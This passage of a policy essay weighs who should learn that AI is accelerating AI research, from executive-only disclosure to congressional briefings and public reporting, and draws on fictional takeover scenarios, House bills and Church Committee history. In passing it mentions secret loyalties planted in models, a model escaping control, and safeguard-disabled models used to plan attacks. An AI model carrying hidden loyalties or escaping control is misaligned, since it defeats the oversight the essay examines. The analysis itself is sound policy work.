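Telling only the executive informs one of these groups, or two if officials pass the information to a body such as CAISI. The centralised project that Hastings-Woodhouse described would inform more of them, because its board and internal auditors would receive the reports, but legislators would still not receive them.

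Davidson and colleagues also wanted companies to share access to their models, with different arrangements for different abilities. People who defend critical systems would get advanced hacking ability before anyone else, which resembles the "trusted partners" arrangement of June 2026. Employees and auditors would share access to AI research ability, so that nobody could plant a secret loyalty in a model that was too sophisticated for the others to find. The public would normally get access to models skilled at political strategy. If that was too dangerous, a range of trusted people, including members of all political parties, would get the same access as the head of state.

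Davidson and colleagues accepted that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they argued that a government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing information they were used to receiving. This is a reason to start sharing the information early, before anyone has much to gain from withholding it.

### Two invented scenarios

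Two published scenarios describe how secret capabilities might turn into political power. Both are fiction, and neither is evidence that the events will happen.

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to abuse it from the start, or they may drift from the company's goals to their own. They use the model to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. Corporate wrongdoing on this scale would once have needed many employees and left a paper trail. The government knows too little about the model to intervene, and the group eventually becomes able to challenge the government. This is mainly a warning about telling nobody, since an informed security agency might have stopped the group.

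The other scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025. In February 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model that greatly speeds up its research. The only people who know the model's full abilities are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies. OpenBrain keeps the executive informed because the executive is "basically the only actor that can stop them now".

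The group of people who know then shrinks, as the government requires security clearances and the company sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. Rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has the president's support. The White House draws up plans to seize the rivals' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

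The public first hears of OpenBrain's latest model in October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by creating an "Oversight Committee" of company leaders and government representatives, and tells the public that it has brought the company under control. The committee's members all come from the two organisations that already knew, and none of them is a legislator or judge. In one of the story's two endings, the committee gains control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, and with it power over humanity's future. The committee uses that power fairly well, though nobody outside it could have forced it to.

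The story does not present that ending as a recommendation. It also offers some comfort to defenders of secrecy, because an employee leaks the memo and exposes the arrangement after eight months. But leaks are a check only while the company still employs people who understand what is going on.

### Whether telling nobody would be worse

The main objection to the critics' argument is that company leaders can also abuse a powerful model, and the executive branch is well placed to stop them. A company leader without government oversight might be more dangerous than one who has to answer to the NSA. If so, telling only the executive branch lowers the total risk of abuse, even though it gives officials new opportunities to abuse the model themselves.

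Researchers who worry about concentrated power have proposed telling the executive. Davidson and colleagues included executive officials among the people who should know. Stix and colleagues would have companies give the details to staff who use the model and to a government agency, which could veto some decisions. The public would get only a general outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Stix and colleagues did not name legislators among the recipients, so their proposal comes quite close to executive-only disclosure.

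Suppose, for illustration, that each outside body that knows about a model stops half of all attempts to misuse it. If one body knows, 50 per cent of attempts succeed. If three bodies know and act independently, 12.5 per cent succeed (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Three agencies under one president are not independent. Suppose each agency alone would stop half of all misuses, but all three stand aside in the 40 per cent of cases where the president supports the misuse. Each agency must then stop five out of six misuses in the remaining cases. If their failures in those cases are independent, all three would fail together in only one in 216 of them, so the president would have supported almost every successful misuse. Telling three agencies instead of one would therefore reduce successful misuses only from 50 to just over 40 per cent. If the company also told a committee that did not answer to the president,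 and the committee stopped half of the remaining misuses, the figure would fall to about 20 per cent.

Telling the executive may also lead to misuses that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose company leaders would carry out ten misuses if no outsider knew about their model, and telling one agency stops five of them. If officials then carry out three misuses of their own, the total falls to eight, but if they carry out seven, it rises to twelve. If an independent committee were also told and stopped half of all these misuses, the total would be four or six. Telling only the executive may therefore be safer than telling nobody but more dangerous than telling the executive and a committee together.

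These sums assume that each body is told in time, understands what it is told and can act on it. A committee that could only listen would stop far fewer than half of misuses, and one run by the president's allies might act like a fourth executive agency. The sums also leave out leaks and theft, which become more likely as more people know, and they treat the company and the executive as separate. If the two cooperate in a misuse, as they could have through the committee in *AI 2027*, telling the executive provides no check.

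### Rivals, courts and the speed of research

The executive is also less united than the argument implies. Agencies compete for money and influence, and their staff talk to journalists. In 2026 unnamed sources revealed the order that stopped CAISI publishing, and people briefed on the secret testing framework described it to reporters within days. But rivalry is an unreliable check, since a president can dismiss the head of an agency and restrict a secret to a few people. The companies' warnings to the government about encryption stayed secret for months.

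Courts can stop a president only if someone brings a case. Protect Democracy could sue for the testing framework because it knew the framework existed, and even then the government withheld it. Under deep secrecy, outsiders do not know that anything is being withheld, so they would not know to sue. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about AI and democracy, argues that new laws alone could not control an executive that had superintelligence, and that overseers would need AI of their own. This claim is speculative, but judges already work more slowly than the officials they review, and AI could widen the gap.

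The American states are a stronger obstacle to a takeover by force, because they have their own police and courts and a president cannot dismiss a governor. But Davidson and colleagues noted that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. State control of elections would also do little against a slower takeover, in which a leader uses exclusive access to win votes that the states then count honestly.

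Competition between companies is another reason to doubt exclusive access, but it limits the power of any one company more than the power of the executive. Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses separately, so neither had that ability to itself, but both told the same government. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, another fictional scenario, three American companies race each other while the White House places military and intelligence staff on all three security teams. The White House could learn about all three companies' work, while each company would know mainly about its own.

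The argument also depends on how fast the research moves. Even very capable AI researchers need computing power and time to run experiments. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. In July 2025, three months after publication, the authors pushed back their central forecast for AI programmers of that quality by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

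If acceleration is modest, rivals can keep up and legislators have time to respond, so a few months of secrecy does less harm. Kokotajlo and Larsen now want to slow development deliberately. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they and four co-authors proposed spreading the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year, and said the extra time would help to solve several problems, including concentrated power. Legislators would need to know how much faster the research was going to tell whether they had years or months to act, and telling only the executive keeps that figure from them.

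## The case for briefing legislators in confidence

Congress could learn how fast AI research is moving without the public learning it too. Under this proposal, certain legislators and their staff with security clearances would receive whatever a company told the security agencies about AI-driven acceleration. Supporters can accept nearly every argument for hiding the information from foreign governments. Unlike defenders of executive-only disclosure, they think Congress should be among those who receive it.

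### What Congress must know to use its powers

Congress can restrain a president in several ways, and all of them depend on information. It decides what agencies may spend, so if it knew that the NSA relied on one company's unreleased model, it could withhold money until the agency explained what the model was for. It writes the laws, and a rule that works when models improve once a year may be useless when they improve every month. Its committees can demand documents and testimony, but they have to know whom to ask. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominee to run an agency. As a last resort, the House can impeach officials and the Senate can remove them, for example if they used exclusive access to a model against their political opponents.

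In 1964 the White House falsely told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress gave President Johnson very broad authority to use force in Vietnam. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, discusses this case in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book about governments' secret use of AI. In the Miller Center's extract from the book, *Losing public law values*, Deeks argues that Congress would probably not have granted so much authority if more of its members had known the truth. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress received false information rather than none. But legislators who believed that AI research was still moving at its old pace could make a similar mistake, such as giving the executive sweeping powers over AI companies.

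The NSA's reported practice of slowing or rejecting unreleased models raises the same problem today. VandeHei found it "not entirely clear" why officials kept the practice quiet. A legislator who doesn't know that the agency rejected a model can't ask what legal authority it had to do so, or whether it rejected the right model.

Two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, testified to a House subcommittee. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), he urged Congress not to let any administration withhold information that it needs for its constitutional role. He blamed excessive classification and excessive protection of companies' commercial information. He was speaking generally, but both could keep Congress from learning that AI is speeding up AI research, because the pace of a company's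 research may be both a trade secret and a government secret. Guariglia also wanted more disclosure to the public, so his testimony supports briefing Congress but not limiting disclosure to Congress.

### Deeks's double black box

The outer box in Deeks's title is government secrecy, which keeps outsiders from seeing what the security agencies do. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers may not understand. Together they make it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and harder to make them give reasons or answer for mistakes. Deeks focused on these four values because people who disagree about what the government should do with AI might still agree on them.

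Deeks's main proposal borrows from the law on covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the United States does not acknowledge. The president has to approve such operations personally and inform Congress. Deeks said in a podcast, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), that a new statute could require the same for very risky uses of AI in national security, with agencies and their lawyers making recommendations to the president.

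If Congress could not agree on such a statute, Deeks wanted it at least to require reports. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article previewing the book, she pointed to existing reports on offensive cyber operations, surveillance and the use of military force. She also suggested a joint House and Senate committee on AI, with a permanent expert staff and a subcommittee for national security. The book goes further on nuclear weapons and proposes banning AI from their command and control.

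These proposals deal with AI that the government uses, whereas AI-driven acceleration happens inside a company. An official who hears that a company's research has sped up has not used any AI, so a law modelled on the covert-action rules might require no notice until a president approved some risky use of the resulting model. By then Congress could have missed months of the acceleration. Regular reports would suit the problem better. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice raised a related difficulty in a review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Existing notification laws are written for separate, identifiable actions, but AI systems may run all day in the background, so Congress would have to decide which events it wanted to hear about.

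Deeks also assumed in the book that artificial general intelligence was not imminent. When Rozenshtein questioned this, she said that such AI would probably make the problem worse. The agencies that controlled it would gain a lot of power, and Congress would struggle to understand it because it has too few resources and is too politically divided.

She also argues that if legislators regularly ask officials why an AI system recommended one target over another, officials have a reason to buy systems that can explain their recommendations. By the same reasoning, a committee that asked the NSA every few months how much faster each company's research was going would give the agency a reason to find out.

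### Three circles of legislators

The smallest group Congress could use is the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. With two parties, it splits four to four whoever wins the elections. Its members could take a complaint straight to the president, and the majority leaders could bring a bill to a vote quickly. But they would have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to vote for it without telling them why. They are also very busy and often hear the most sensitive secrets without their staff, so they would depend on the official briefing them to point out what mattered.

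Even eight people may not keep a secret. Mark Warner, who revealed the Mythos test in a public hearing, is one of them.

The full intelligence committees have about 40 members between them, plus several dozen cleared staff. They write the annual bill that authorises the intelligence agencies' work. Part of that bill is secret, so they could limit how an agency used a model without revealing that the model existed. Their staff follow the NSA all year and could compare each briefing with the last, which is essential for judging a rate of progress. But most of their expertise is in intelligence, not in how AI laboratories work. Both chambers reserve seats on these committees for members of the appropriations, armed services, judiciary and foreign affairs committees, but not of the commerce committees.

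That omission is one reason to consider briefing more committees. The commerce committees would probably write any civilian rules for AI companies, and the Senate's also oversees the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's purchases of AI, and the appropriations committees control funding. Together, these six House and Senate committees could do the most about faster AI research, and they would add knowledge of industry and military procurement, though not necessarily of AI. Briefing all their members would add more than 200 people, or 12 if only the chair and senior minority member of each committee were included.

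In September 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for an even wider classified briefing, for all 100 senators, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). It would cover how the administration was testing advanced models, keeping technology from China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. His announcement gave no date for the briefing and did not list research acceleration among the subjects.

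Briefing a group of legislators adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already know. Suppose 1,000 people at a company and in the agencies know how fast its research is going, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. Telling the Gang of Eight raises this to 64 per cent, telling 100 members and staff of the intelligence committees to 67 per cent, and telling 300 people across all the committees to 73 per cent. If legislators and their staff were ten times as likely to leak it as everybody else, the figures would be 66, 87 and 98 per cent.

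These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the case for briefing legislators depends a good deal on whether politicians are less discreet than engineers and officials. It also depends on what they could leak, and the briefings need not include the company's training methods. Briefing the intelligence committees and the 12 leaders of the other committees therefore looks like a reasonable compromise. They have staff who can follow the subject and the power to act on what they hear, and telling them carries less risk of a leak than telling several hundred people.

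### Problems that better briefings could solve

Many people doubt that legislators would understand what they were told. Deeks writes that Congress has persistently struggled with technically complex programmes, even when the right committees had access to them. Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate detailed information about AI systems. Some members openly share this doubt. In April 2026 members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw how people could use AI models with disabled safeguards to plan a bombing or a school shooting. Afterwards Andy Ogles, a Republican, told reporters that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios.

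But the same demonstration persuaded several members within minutes that the matter was urgent. Research acceleration is harder to show, because members can't watch it happen in a committee room, but it is not especially hard to explain. A legislator doesn't need to understand neural networks to grasp that a company now does in a month what took it six months last year. Checking whether the company measured this properly is harder, and is a job for expert staff.

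The executive branch has the same weakness. Deeks cites interviews by staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, in which many officials freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. In a case that did not involve AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to a court. This is not a reason to keep information from the agencies, which hire specialists. Congress could do the same through the joint committee that Deeks proposed.

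By late 2026, Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026). Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Outside experts can teach senators what to ask, but experts without clearances can't check classified answers.

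Committees may also grow too friendly with the agencies they oversee. The intelligence committees depend on the NSA for much of what they know about it, and their members may come to see its critics as naive. Briefing more committees would help, because a commerce committee has less reason to protect the NSA, though it may be friendlier to the companies. If the companies also reported to the committees separately, members could compare their accounts with the agency's.

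### Objections to secret briefings of any kind

Even with better staff, legislators who learn something alarming in a classified briefing can't tell their constituents or most of their colleagues. If they do nothing, officials may later say that Congress knew and did not object, which makes the members look complicit. This problem is worst for the Gang of Eight, who may have nobody to consult. Members of a full committee can at least argue with one another, put objections in writing and vote on secret parts of a bill. Both chambers also have procedures for releasing classified information over a president's objection. Not briefing members would protect them from complicity, but it would also leave them unable to prevent anything they would have objected to.

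A majority loyal to the president might be fully briefed and still do nothing. The minority would be briefed too, but it usually can't issue subpoenas or pass bills alone, and removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. Even without a loyal majority, legislators may not agree on what to do. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that by late September 2026 it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election. Deeks accepted that Congress might choose not to restrain the agencies if China seemed to be pulling ahead.

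Not all Republicans deferred to the White House in 2026, however. Senator Ted Budd had asked it to let CAISI publish, and Senator Todd Young pressed the White House for more oversight of AI, according to Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. Majorities also change, and Democrats, who won the Senate in November, take control in January 2027. If a law had required regular reports throughout 2026, the new committee chairs would inherit a year of figures. They may now have to start by asking whether any exist.

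Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, object to closed sessions for a different reason. In 2023 Schumer held nine private forums where technology executives and others spoke to senators about AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Hickok and Rotenberg argue that this secrecy helped defeat the bills that followed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and it is hard to know how much difference open hearings would have made.

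The forums are a poor guide to briefings on real secrets because they dealt with general policy, most of which senators could have discussed in public. But Hickok and Rotenberg identify a political problem that even an excellent classified briefing would have. A senator who wants to limit a company's automated research has to win votes, and building public support for a law is difficult when the best reason for it is classified.

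## The case for telling the public or a civilian regulator

A senator who is alarmed by a classified briefing cannot tell voters what was in it. Two proposals would change that. One is to tell the public when a company's own AI systems are speeding up its research, and roughly by how much. The other is to give oversight to a civilian agency, whose officials can explain their decisions in open hearings and in court. Many people support both, but either could be adopted without the other, since an agency could keep companies' reports secret and a company could publish a figure that no agency has checked.

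### Deciding openly to keep a secret

Citizens of a democracy should be able to judge what their government does, but some policies stop working once they are public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is open to debate. For example, a city can keep the number plates of its unmarked police cars secret while still debating whether police should use such cars.

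Congress could debate AI-driven acceleration in the same way. Without revealing any figures, members could argue in public about whether companies may withhold figures on the pace of their research, who should see them first, and when everyone else should.

Telling only the executive branch, as companies could do in 2026, fails Thompson's test. No public rule states that a company may tell only the NSA, and outsiders can't find out whether any company has done so. The June executive order came closer to passing the test on hacking ability, because it announced a classified benchmark, but officials then refused to publish the rules for using it. The test is meant for governments, so a company can keep its own figures secret without failing it. The test starts to apply when officials receive those figures and act on them.

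In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) developed the idea of a public that first decides how much openness to give up, then lives for a while without knowing what officials are doing, and later finds out and judges whether it approves. Officials can reveal a flaw in encryption once it is repaired, but faster AI research has no equivalent repair to wait for, so a law would have to set the date when the public finds out.

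Pozen also imagined health officials who discover a new virus and say nothing for a while to avoid a panic. They know more than anyone about the virus, but they have no special skill in weighing the risk of panic against people's chance to protect themselves. Similarly, the NSA can judge whether a model is dangerous in a hacker's hands, but it has no expertise in what faster AI research would mean for jobs, schools or elections. If experts on those subjects don't know that the research is speeding up, they can't advise the agency.

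Thompson made an exception for policies that need complete secrecy because admitting to them, even in general terms, would ruin them. He gave no examples, but Pozen suggested a CIA plot to kill a foreign leader. Using AI to speed up AI research is a poor candidate for the exception, because companies have already said publicly that they are pursuing it.

The test demands less than many campaigners want, though. Congress could meet it by debating the matter openly and then voting to keep every figure secret. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that the principles behind the public's right to government information also limit that right, because lawmakers decide how far it extends. A defender of secrecy could add that Congress has already exempted classified information and trade secrets from the Freedom of Information Act, but those exemptions are decades old and are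 weak evidence that anyone has agreed to this particular secret. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, concluded that democratic principles raise the right questions about secrecy but often don't settle them. The case for publishing the size of the acceleration therefore has to rest on what people and rivals could do with that information.

### The fact, the size and the method

The usual objection to publicity is that it helps foreign rivals. How far it does depends on what a company publishes.

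The fact that AI is speeding up AI research is already public. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. George Whitesides' office cites the statement as a reason for legislation in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. But the fact alone is of little use to the public, because it doesn't show whether research is moving 10% faster or ten times faster.

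How a company uses AI to speed up its research, including which experiments it has automated, is the information most useful to rivals and least useful to voters. Hardly anyone who wants more openness asks for it.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the size of the speedup. A rival that learned that a company's research had become five times faster would know that the investment had worked, and might copy it. Pozen noted that outsiders can combine small disclosures into a picture of the whole, as intelligence agencies routinely do. A monthly figure broken down by task could show which kind of work the models had taken over, which would reveal part of the method. A rough range for the whole company, such as less than twice the normal pace, two to five times, or more than five, would reveal much less.

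Publishing the figure after a delay would also help, but a fixed delay works badly. If research is running at twice the normal pace, a six-month delay hides a year of progress at the normal pace. If it is running at five times the normal pace, the same delay hides two and a half years. A fixed delay would therefore do the most harm when the public most needed the figure, so the delay should shorten as research speeds up.

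Even a rough range for how much AI is speeding up AI research would be useful to state officials planning for unemployment, students choosing a degree and legislators drafting AI rules. None of them needs to know how the company achieved the speedup. The range would be only as reliable as the measurement behind it, which is one reason for someone outside the company to check that measurement.

### Twenty-eight organisations and a congresswoman

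On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for stronger federal AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list. The signatories agree on little else. They included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the consumer group Public Citizen, opponents of mass surveillance and an association of voice actors.

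In line with Thompson's distinction, they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details published. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which did not sign, made much the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

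Besides citing public trust, the signatories argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules and shut out smaller competitors. They also said Congress needed full access while it was writing its own rules. People on the left and right suspected that the framework was really a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only", and Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

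The letter was about a process for testing models and did not mention research acceleration. Publishing the framework would have shown the public how officials review a model before release, but not how much of a company's research the model was doing. Still, the range of signatories suggests that open rules have support well beyond the groups that usually worry about AI.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected both to the secrecy and to who was in charge. She said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security apparatus. A civilian regulator normally proposes its rules in public, takes comments and defends the rules in court. Its records are unclassified unless someone has a reason to classify them, whereas much of the NSA's work is secret from the start. The NSA has more expertise in hacking,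 but a civilian agency could ask it for technical help and still make the decision itself.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that covers models a company uses only internally. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and a report when they release a new model.

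The more revealing material stays confidential. These developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain the summaries under the state's public records law, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to forward them to the state legislature. A company whose models were doing most of its research might say so in a summary, but it would have to only if it thought this bore on a catastrophic risk, which the law defines mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage.

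New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The reports go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires companies to report how much faster their research has become.

### Two bills in the House

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and override the state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as one part of a larger draft the pair had released earlier.

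Large developers would have to publish a risk framework, including how they decide whether to use a model internally. An outside auditor would check each year whether they were following it, and the developers would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would also have to publish a report on the model when deploying it. But the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so no report would be required for a model that never left the company. A company that released a model confidentially for security reasons, perhaps to a few trusted partners, could delay publication and send the report to the Under Secretary instead.

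As in California, companies would send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon or a model escaping control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Faster AI research is not one of those kinds of incident. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a company would not have to assess whether officials might use its model to entrench themselves by legal means.

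Only the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals directly with AI speeding up AI research. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in late August. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were handing research over to machines.

The bill works through the testing agreements that companies sign with NIST, the parent body of CAISI. NIST could not sign an agreement to test a model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI systems had helped build that model. NIST could ask for any measurements the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. Its evaluators would also have to test whether the new model could do AI research by itself. This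 information is close to what an official would need to work out how much AI was speeding up the research, and a company could supply it without revealing its training techniques.

The bill has large gaps, however. Taking part in NIST's evaluations would remain voluntary, Harrigan's office said, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A company that disliked the questions could refuse to sign, and NIST would then lose the chance to test its model. A company could also stop keeping the most revealing measurements. The bill adds no duty to publish the answers or give them to Congress. If NIST asked and then stayed silent, the public would know only that an answer probably existed.

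Neither bill appears to have reached a House vote by early December 2026. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Meanwhile, two companies have given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, the research group that had analysed the Hugging Face breach, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential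 information and ask for a delay.

People who work inside a company can see how it uses its models, so they may be better able than CAISI's testers to judge how much AI is speeding up research. It is unclear whether they could publish the answer, because OpenAI might well regard the pace of its research as confidential, and an agreed scope might not include it.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit anyone.

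The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed assessor and give it access to their records, staff and systems, including those involved in internal use. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each type of redaction, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Officials could challenge excessive redactions. The full reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

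### A civilian agency still answers to the president

The Commerce Department, like the NSA, is part of the executive branch. According to press reports, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing, even though it was a civilian body. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, appoint the new Under Secretary without a Senate vote. A president who wanted to keep the pace of AI research quiet could easily find officials who agreed.

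A statute can still make secrecy harder. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary order the suspension of a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. Such an order would be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to send every order to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers within three days and publish any final order, with redactions. The NSA could then no longer quietly block a model on those grounds, as it reportedly did in 2026. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an informal request that a company chose to accept.

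But the bill gives Congress very little ordinary information about internal use. From 2028, legislators would receive an annual report of safety incidents with the companies' names removed, but they would have no right to the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. State attorneys general could apparently receive those summaries by opting in, so they might know more about a company's internal models than the congressional committees that oversee the Commerce Department.

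## What the Church Committee found about secret powers used in domestic politics

Critics of executive-only disclosure fear that officials would use a secret AI capability against their opponents at home. American intelligence agencies have used earlier capabilities this way, and the fullest record comes from the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated them in 1975 and 1976. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, chaired the committee, and John Tower of Texas was the senior Republican. The Senate created it in January 1975, after the press accused the CIA of spying on the antiwar movement, to investigate charges of "illegal, improper or unethical" activity. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) sets out the committee's main findings, and supplementary volumes cover individual agencies.

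### What the committee could see

The committee's staff read classified files, questioned officials and sent written questions to the agencies, but they relied on the agencies to find the documents. Snider, who joined the staff as a lawyer at 30, recalled in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that many of the people the committee hired were unfamiliar with foreign intelligence. The NSA was especially obscure. At the first public hearing on the agency, Church said that most Americans did not know its name (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*).

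The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how hard it was to learn about the NSA's largest secret, SHAMROCK. In this operation, telegraph companies gave the agency copies of international telegrams. The committee's staff found a hint of it in another inquiry's papers in May 1975. They asked the NSA about it in June but got no confirmation. In July the agency replied that the subject was so sensitive that it would tell only Senators Church and Tower, but it was slow to arrange a briefing. Newspapers published parts of the story that summer, and the NSA gave its first detailed account in September.

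The NSA assured the committee that it had checked all its documents on SHAMROCK. In March 1976, as the report was about to be printed, the Defense Department disclosed that the NSA had found another file, which a junior employee had been keeping. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives a month later. The committee's main volume dates SHAMROCK from 1947, but the late documents show that it began in 1945. The NSA had already destroyed much of its early material on Americans.

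### Spying and sabotage at home

The committee counted people and letters where it could. These are its figures for five of the programmes:

| Programme | Years | Scale | Official aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI mail opening | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters in eight cities | Find foreign spies |
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of nearly 1.5 million names | Learn about Soviet intelligence |
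| CIA Operation CHAOS | 1967–1973 | 300,000 people in an index, with files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups | Find foreign influence on protest movements |
| Army intelligence files | Mid-1960s–1971 | About 100,000 Americans | Prepare for civil disorder |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) files | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 people and groups | Check that activists paid their taxes |

What the agencies did often didn't match their official aims. Army agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they thought a dissident might be there. The IRS started tax investigations for political reasons. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, for more than 25 years to see whether it had communist connections, although a report in the first year found that the group tended to avoid such connections.

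From 1956 to 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO program tried to disrupt dissident groups as well as watch them, because senior officials thought the law was too weak to control these groups and the courts had restricted the FBI too much. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. They also obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an IRS investigation to keep the leader away from the Democratic National Convention.

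From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, the FBI campaigned to destroy his influence. The bureau bugged his hotel rooms and sent him a recording, with a note that King and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. Agents tried to discredit him with members of Congress, foreign leaders, churches and the press, and the bureau planned to choose his replacement as leader of the civil rights movement. One of its stated worries was that King might give up non-violence, and the Church Committee concluded that the FBI had set out to destroy a non-violent man in case he changed his mind.

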